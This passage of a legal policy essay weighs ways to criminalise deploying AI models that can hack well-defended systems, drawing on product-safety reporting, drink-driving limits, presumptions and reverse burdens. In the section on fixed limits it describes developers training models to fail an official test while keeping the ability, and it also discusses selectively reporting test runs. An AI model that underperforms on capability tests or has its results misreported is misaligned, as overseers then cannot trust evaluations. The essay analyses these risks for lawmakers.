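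The other version is to stay silent, which American law already punishes for ordinary consumer products. Companies must report "immediately" to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) when they get information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect. Arnold & Porter's *In Benchmark Product Safety Case, Corporate Executives Sentenced to Prison* (2025) explains that directors and officers who knowingly and wilfully break this rule can go to prison for up to five years.

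Charley Loh and Simon Chu were the first executives to stand trial for it. They ran and partly owned Gree USA, which imported dehumidifiers from China. According to the indictment, as summarised in Retail & Consumer Products Law's *Corporate Executives Are Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution* (2025), a customer sent them a video of a burning dehumidifier in July 2012. In August, Chu had the plastic tested.

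The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (2024) describes what happened next. The two men discussed a recall, passed the CPSC's recall handbook to other officers and talked about their own criminal liability. On 19 September they met the manufacturer's representatives, confirmed the defects and agreed to "handle it cold" for six to nine months. An outside laboratory then reported serious safety hazards, and their lawyer warned them that they had to report. They did so in March and April 2013, but told the CPSC that the machines were "safe for use as intended". Between January and April their companies sold 285,596 of the machines.

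Some of the best evidence came from a lawsuit in which the executives' company had won a $42.5 million judgment against the manufacturer. Foley & Lardner's *Lying Is More Expensive than Telling the Truth* (2023) recounts that one of the executives testified in that case that he had thought they should report, but that "we are really afraid, because we are a small company". The judge asked whether he had personally believed in September 2012 that there should be a recall, and he said yes. Prosecutors later used the transcript at the criminal trial.

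In November 2023, the jury convicted both men of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the United States by obstructing the CPSC, but acquitted them of wire fraud. Prosecutors asked for ten years, the defence asked for probation, and in June 2025 Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Chu to 38 months and Loh to 40. She didn't hold them accountable for harm that occurred before they knew beyond question about the danger, according to Courthouse News' *California executives sent to prison for selling dangerous dehumidifiers* (2025). Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025) reported that month that both men had appealed to the Ninth Circuit, so it is worth checking what that court decided before relying on the convictions.

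Gree USA pleaded guilty, and two foreign affiliates agreed to pay $91 million to defer prosecution. Loh's lawyer complained that the Chinese executives who had pressed for the delay escaped prosecution. A prosecutor said it was practically impossible to charge people living in China, and the same would be true of executives at a Chinese AI developer.

A similar law for AI would make the prosecutor's job much easier. She wouldn't have to prove that the model could break into well-defended systems, only that the executive had information that reasonably supported that conclusion and knowingly kept quiet. Three verified break-ins might well be enough, even if a jury still doubted that the model had the ability. Most of the other evidence would be emails, minutes and the dates on test reports, which jurors are used to judging.

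How quickly the developer has to report would need some thought. The CPSC expects a report within 24 hours, but presumes that a company unsure of its duty needs no more than ten working days to investigate. The judge in Loh and Chu's case told the jury only that a report had to be prompt and without unnecessary delay. Ten working days might be enough to repeat a few hundred hacking runs, but not to organise a trial of whether a model helps people in a laboratory.

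The report's accuracy also matters. Royal Sovereign, a New Jersey company, told the CPSC in 2010 that it knew of two fires in its air conditioners when it knew of at least 16. It pleaded guilty, and in April 2026 a court fined it $8 million on top of a civil penalty of about $16 million, according to Retail & Consumer Products Law's *Criminal Sentencing in Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026). A developer that told the government about two break-ins but left out 14 others would take the same risk.

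But people learn of a defect in dehumidifiers when the machines catch fire and customers complain. An AI model's hidden ability may go unnoticed until somebody looks for it, so a duty to report would cover only developers that had looked, or had heard from someone who had. The duty would also be hard to combine with the example offence, because a developer's report about its model could amount to a confession that it had already broken the law. Selling the dehumidifiers was not in itself a crime before anyone knew about the defect. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't punish a gambler for failing to register when registering would have helped to convict him. A company has no privilege against self-incrimination, but an executive with a personal duty to report might. A legislature that wanted prompt reports could bar their use against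 the person who makes them.

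## Could a statute make the proof easier without being unfair?

A legislature could rewrite the example offence to spare prosecutors the dispute over the word "able". It could make a particular test result the crime, let jurors infer the ability from that result, make the company prove that it took precautions, or punish companies that skip tests or lie about them. Here is the example offence redrafted in each form, with an invented limit of ten break-ins in 200 runs.

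| Form | Redrafted offence | What the prosecution must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed test | Deploying a model that breaks in at least ten times in 200 runs of the approved test | The accused deployed the model; the same version took the test; the testers followed the rules; it broke in at least ten times |
| Presumption | The original offence, but jurors may infer from ten break-ins in the approved test that the model is "able" | Every element of the original offence, with the test result as evidence of ability |
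| Defence for the accused to prove | Deploying a model that breaks into a well-defended system and causes serious damage, unless the company proves that it took reasonable precautions | The company developed and deployed the model; the model broke in; the break-in caused the damage |
| Testing and reporting | Deploying a large model without completing the required tests, or knowingly misreporting the results | The accused deployed the model; it was large enough for the law to apply; a test was missing, or the accused knew that the report was false |

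Fairness favours a fixed rule that people can read in advance. The pace of AI favours a rule that officials can change quickly.

### A fixed limit, as in drink-driving law

New Jersey moved to a fixed blood-alcohol limit for drivers in stages, as the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008) recounts. Under a 1951 law, courts presumed that a driver at 0.15% was intoxicated, which reduced the need for expert witnesses. In 1983 the legislature made driving at 0.10% an offence in itself, and it later lowered the limit to 0.08%. A prosecutor with a valid reading no longer has to show that the driver was impaired. The rule is defensible because researchers had found that almost all drivers do worse at 0.10%, and because people can avoid the offence by not drinking before they drive.

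The reading still has to be right. In *Chun*, twenty drivers challenged the Alcotest, a breath-testing device made by Draeger. A retired judge heard four months of evidence on the court's behalf. Draeger at first refused to disclose the device's source code but later joined the case. Each side then had a software company review the code. The two reviewers disagreed, and the judge heard ten more days of testimony.

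The Alcotest takes two breath samples and measures each with infrared light and with a fuel cell. If the four readings differ too much, it takes a third sample. In that case, the program had six readings to handle but room for only four, so it could leave out the second fuel-cell reading. When that reading was the lowest, the device could report too high a result.

The software also allowed twice the proper difference between readings, so some drivers never got a third test. The court refused to let such results support a conviction on their own. It gave the example of a driver with readings of 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084. All four are at or above the legal limit, but the court would exclude them because 0.080 falls just outside the permitted range around their average.

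Draeger had switched off a feature that shuts the device down after a catastrophic error, but the court saw no evidence that this had caused a wrong result. The defence's expert alleged thousands of other programming errors, which the court dismissed as matters of style or theory.

The court found the Alcotest reliable overall, but imposed conditions:

- The state had to correct the software, check old results for the known errors and recalibrate each device every six months.
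- Only Draeger could change the software, every printout had to show the version, and the state had to give detailed public notice of changes.
- The defence would receive 12 documents about the device's condition and could question the officer who operated it.
- Draeger had to offer training to defence lawyers and their experts at a reasonable cost.

In 2013 the court rejected a claim that the state had failed to carry out this order, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013). But calibration was a worse problem than the software. Prosecutors charged a police coordinator with skipping a temperature check during calibration and falsely certifying that he had followed the procedure. Police had tested 20,667 people on devices he had calibrated. The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018) that results from devices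 calibrated without the check were inadmissible. Cassidy had pleaded guilty solely because of her reading, and she died before the court vacated her conviction.

An official hacking test would need at least as much upkeep, and its targets would soon leak. Developers would see them when their models were tested, and published solutions could end up in the next model's training data. The test would also become outdated, because a system that counts as well defended this year may be an easy target in two years, whereas alcohol affects drivers much as it did in 1983.

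A legal limit would also give developers a reason to train their models to score under it. A driver can't lower his reading without lowering the alcohol in his blood, but a developer could train its model to fail at attacking systems like those in the official test while leaving it able to attack others. Even an honest developer might end up with a similar model by building several versions and releasing the one that scored under the limit.

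The limit involves a trade-off. It protects the accused well, because if the runs are independent, a model with a true success rate of 1% would reach ten break-ins in 200 runs only about once in 25,000 tests. But a model that succeeds 5% of the time would stay below ten in about 45% of tests. If its developer could take the test twice and keep the better result, the chance of passing would rise to about 70%, so the statute would have to count every official result.

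Congress could let an agency replace the targets. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets the Attorney General temporarily ban new drugs, with criminal penalties for making or selling them. Keeping the new targets secret would slow the leaks, but then a developer couldn't tell whether its model was legal. The agency would have to run the test before the model's release and give the developer an answer that prosecutors could not later dispute.

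That would make the offence fair without making the test accurate. AI testers have no equivalent of the solutions of known alcohol concentration that technicians use to check an Alcotest. Those checks helped persuade the *Chun* court to trust the device, even though neither side's software reviewers had noticed a calculation that raised some fuel-cell readings.

### A presumption that the model is dangerous

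A legislature could instead keep "able" as an element and tell jurors what to conclude from a test result. American courts would strike down the strongest version of such a law. David Sandstrom admitted killing a woman but denied that he did so "purposely or knowingly", which the charge required the state to prove. The judge told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed his conviction. Jurors might have thought that they had to find intent, or that Sandstrom had to disprove it, and either interpretation would have relieved the state of its duty under *Winship* to prove every element.

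The presumption in *Carella v. California* (1989) is closer to a test with a fixed limit. The judge had told jurors that anyone who deliberately kept a rented car for five days after the agreement ended "shall be presumed to have embezzled" it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that such instructions undermine the presumption of innocence and take over the jury's job of finding the facts. An instruction that a model "shall be presumed" able to hack after ten break-ins would have the same defect.

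A judge may, however, tell jurors that they can draw a conclusion if they wish. In *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979), police stopped a car carrying three men and a 16-year-old girl, and found two large handguns in the girl's open handbag. Under New York law, the presence of a gun in a car was evidence that everyone in the car possessed it. The judge told the jurors they could ignore this presumption. They convicted all four of possessing the handguns but acquitted them of possessing a machine gun and heroin found in the boot, despite almost identical instructions.

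The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the use of the presumption by five votes to four. If the prosecution has other evidence, a permissive presumption is valid when the presumed fact is more likely than not to follow from the proved one. If the prosecution relies on the presumption alone, the proved fact must be enough to establish guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. *Mandatory and Permissive Presumptions in Criminal Cases* (Jacobson, 1988) argues that the distinction between permissive and mandatory presumptions has caused confusion and serves no practical purpose.

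Suppose an approved test flags 90% of the models that can break into well-defended systems and 10% of those that can't. If ten of every 100 models can do it, the test will correctly flag nine and wrongly flag nine. A flagged model would then be no more likely to have the ability than to lack it, so the presumption would be invalid. If 30 of every 100 can do it, about 79% of the flagged models have the ability. That would be enough to uphold the presumption under *Allen*, but not enough to convict without other evidence.

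The presumption could therefore become valid just because other companies' models had improved, which is an odd reason for the law to treat the accused differently. The presumption also wouldn't save the prosecutor much work, because jurors can already draw sensible conclusions from ten break-ins, and the prosecutor would still need the other evidence that made the original offence hard to prove.

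### A defence that the company must prove

The UK already holds large organisations liable for failing to prevent certain crimes. Under section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, an organisation commits an offence if an employee or other associate commits fraud to benefit it or, in some cases, its clients. It has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The offence took effect on 1 September 2025 and carries an unlimited fine, as Birketts' *New failure to prevent fraud* explains.

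*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes adapting this offence to AI. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold, and that the company had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use. The company would escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Slabe places this burden on the company because it holds the evidence.

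Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser, considers a simpler reform proposed by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, which would treat a company's AI like an employee and hold the company responsible for what the AI does. Slabe objects that the company's safeguards would then have no bearing on its guilt, and that courts would have to find a guilty state of mind in a pattern of AI behaviour. He also rejects criminal liability with no defence, because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction carries.

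Slabe's offence would fit the Hugging Face break-in much better than the example offence does. If the damage reached the threshold, nobody would have to argue about whether OpenAI had deployed its internal research model. But the prosecution would have to wait until harm had occurred, and supporters of a capability offence want to avoid that wait. His offence also requires less proof of wrongdoing than the fraud offence. Under section 199, the prosecution must prove that somebody committed fraud, and did so dishonestly, before the company has to defend its procedures. Under Slabe's proposal, an AI system with no state of mind could cause the harm, and the company would then have to prove that it had been careful.

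American courts would probably accept that. Gordon Patterson, the defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Patterson v. New York* (1977), had shot a man he saw with his estranged wife. New York defined murder as intentional killing but let the accused reduce it to manslaughter by proving extreme emotional disturbance. The Court held that the state could place this burden on Patterson because the defence didn't contradict any element of murder. Two years earlier, in *Mullaney v. Wilbur*, it had struck down a Maine rule that made malice an element of murder but presumed it unless the accused proved provocation.

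The two states had required the accused to prove much the same thing, so the result depended heavily on how each legislature had written its statute. Justice Powell complained in dissent that *Patterson* drained *Winship* "of much of its vitality". The majority said there were "obviously constitutional limits" on turning elements into defences, but didn't define them precisely. Slabe describes his own proposal as, in substance, a negligence offence with the burden reversed. A defence lawyer would quote that description and argue that carelessness is the real crime. Under *Patterson*, the prosecutor could reply that the statute doesn't make carelessness an element.

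A bolder legislature might ban the deployment of every large model but allow developers a defense if they prove that theirs can't hack. That would use the logic of *Patterson* to get around *Winship*. It would also be unfair, because a model's failure to hack in tests can't prove that it is unable to.

English courts look more closely at whether the burden is fair. They distinguish a legal burden, which requires the accused to prove a fact, from an evidential burden, which requires only enough evidence to raise an issue that the prosecution must then disprove. In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), a man charged with being drunk in charge of a car had to prove that he was unlikely to drive while over the limit. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 1 Interactive key cases* explains that the House of Lords accepted this because the law aimed to prevent deaths and the accused knew best whether he was likely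 to drive. Glover's *Sheldrake Regulatory Offences and Reverse Legal Burdens of Proof* examines the counterargument that the likelihood of driving is the core of the offence, so the prosecution should have to prove it.

In an appeal decided at the same time, the Lords reduced a burden in a terrorism law to an evidential one, according to LCCSA's *Attorney-General's Reference No.4 of 2002* (2004). Membership of a banned organisation at the time carried up to ten years in prison, compared with three months for being drunk in charge. English judges would therefore probably accept a reverse burden for a company facing a fine more readily than for an executive facing prison.

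Fairness also depends on what the accused can be expected to know. In *Crown Prosecution Service v Thompson* (2007), a man found in a car could describe his plans, but he didn't know when his alcohol level would fall below the limit, and nobody had called an expert. A developer is in a similar position. It knows what precautions it took and has the records, so asking it to prove them is reasonable, but it may not know everything its model can do.

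This form of offence also adapts fairly well to change, because the meaning of "reasonable precautions" can shift each year without a new statute. The Home Office's *Guidance to organisations on the offence of failure to prevent fraud* is advisory, and officials could issue similar guidance on AI and revise it often. But developers would be less certain about what the law required, and the trial might become an argument between experts about safeguards.

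### Missing tests and false reports

The easiest cases to prove would concern how the developer handled testing. Suppose it had run the whole example test but reported only the 200 failures with plain prompts. Every number in the report would be true, but the government wouldn't learn about any of the break-ins. The law should therefore require developers to report every run. A prosecutor could then compare the report with the company's logs, and wouldn't have to show that the model could break into anything else.

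Federal law already punishes knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a government agency with up to five years in prison. Congress has also made some compliance failures criminal. Slabe's example is TD Bank, which pleaded guilty in 2024 in a case about its inadequate anti-money-laundering programme. He thinks the law could punish a missed deadline or audit without proof of a guilty state of mind. That is fair if the penalty is a modest fine. Prison should require proof that the accused knew the test was missing or the report was false.

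A duty to test also reduces the advantage of not looking for dangerous abilities. A leaked or outdated test does less damage under this duty than under a fixed limit, because it gives the government poorer information but the score doesn't decide whether anyone is guilty. An agency could update the required tools and number of runs every few months, with enough notice for developers to comply. It should avoid a general duty to test "adequately", which would bring back the dispute about how hard testers ought to try.

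The law would also have to say clearly which models and events it covers. A threshold based on the computing used in training, like the one in the Sanders bill, could miss smaller models as training methods improve. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably didn't require anyone to report the Hugging Face break-in.

### Does an easier offence still condemn the danger?

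Slabe objects to relying on reporting rules because they "cannot mark conduct as wrongful". A company that released a model able to shut down hospitals might be convicted only of filing a false report. The public could reasonably feel that the conviction ignored the more serious wrong, as if a court had fined a drunk driver only for an expired licence.

But hiding a danger from the people responsible for preventing it is a serious wrong in itself, and the dehumidifier executives went to prison for it. Drink-driving law also convicts people for exceeding a limit without proof that they drove badly, and few people now regard that offence as a technicality.

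The reply doesn't cover a developer that runs every required test, honestly reports 40 break-ins and releases the model anyway. That developer would have complied with a law that required only testing and reporting. To stop it, the government would need the power to order it not to release the model, and disobeying that order would need to be a crime, as the FRONTIER Act proposes.

A legislature might also want longer sentences for false reports about models that really are dangerous. In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a jury must find beyond reasonable doubt any fact, other than a previous conviction, that raises the maximum sentence. If the maximum were two years for a false report but ten when the model could break into well-defended systems, the prosecutor would still have to prove that capability to get a sentence of more than two years.
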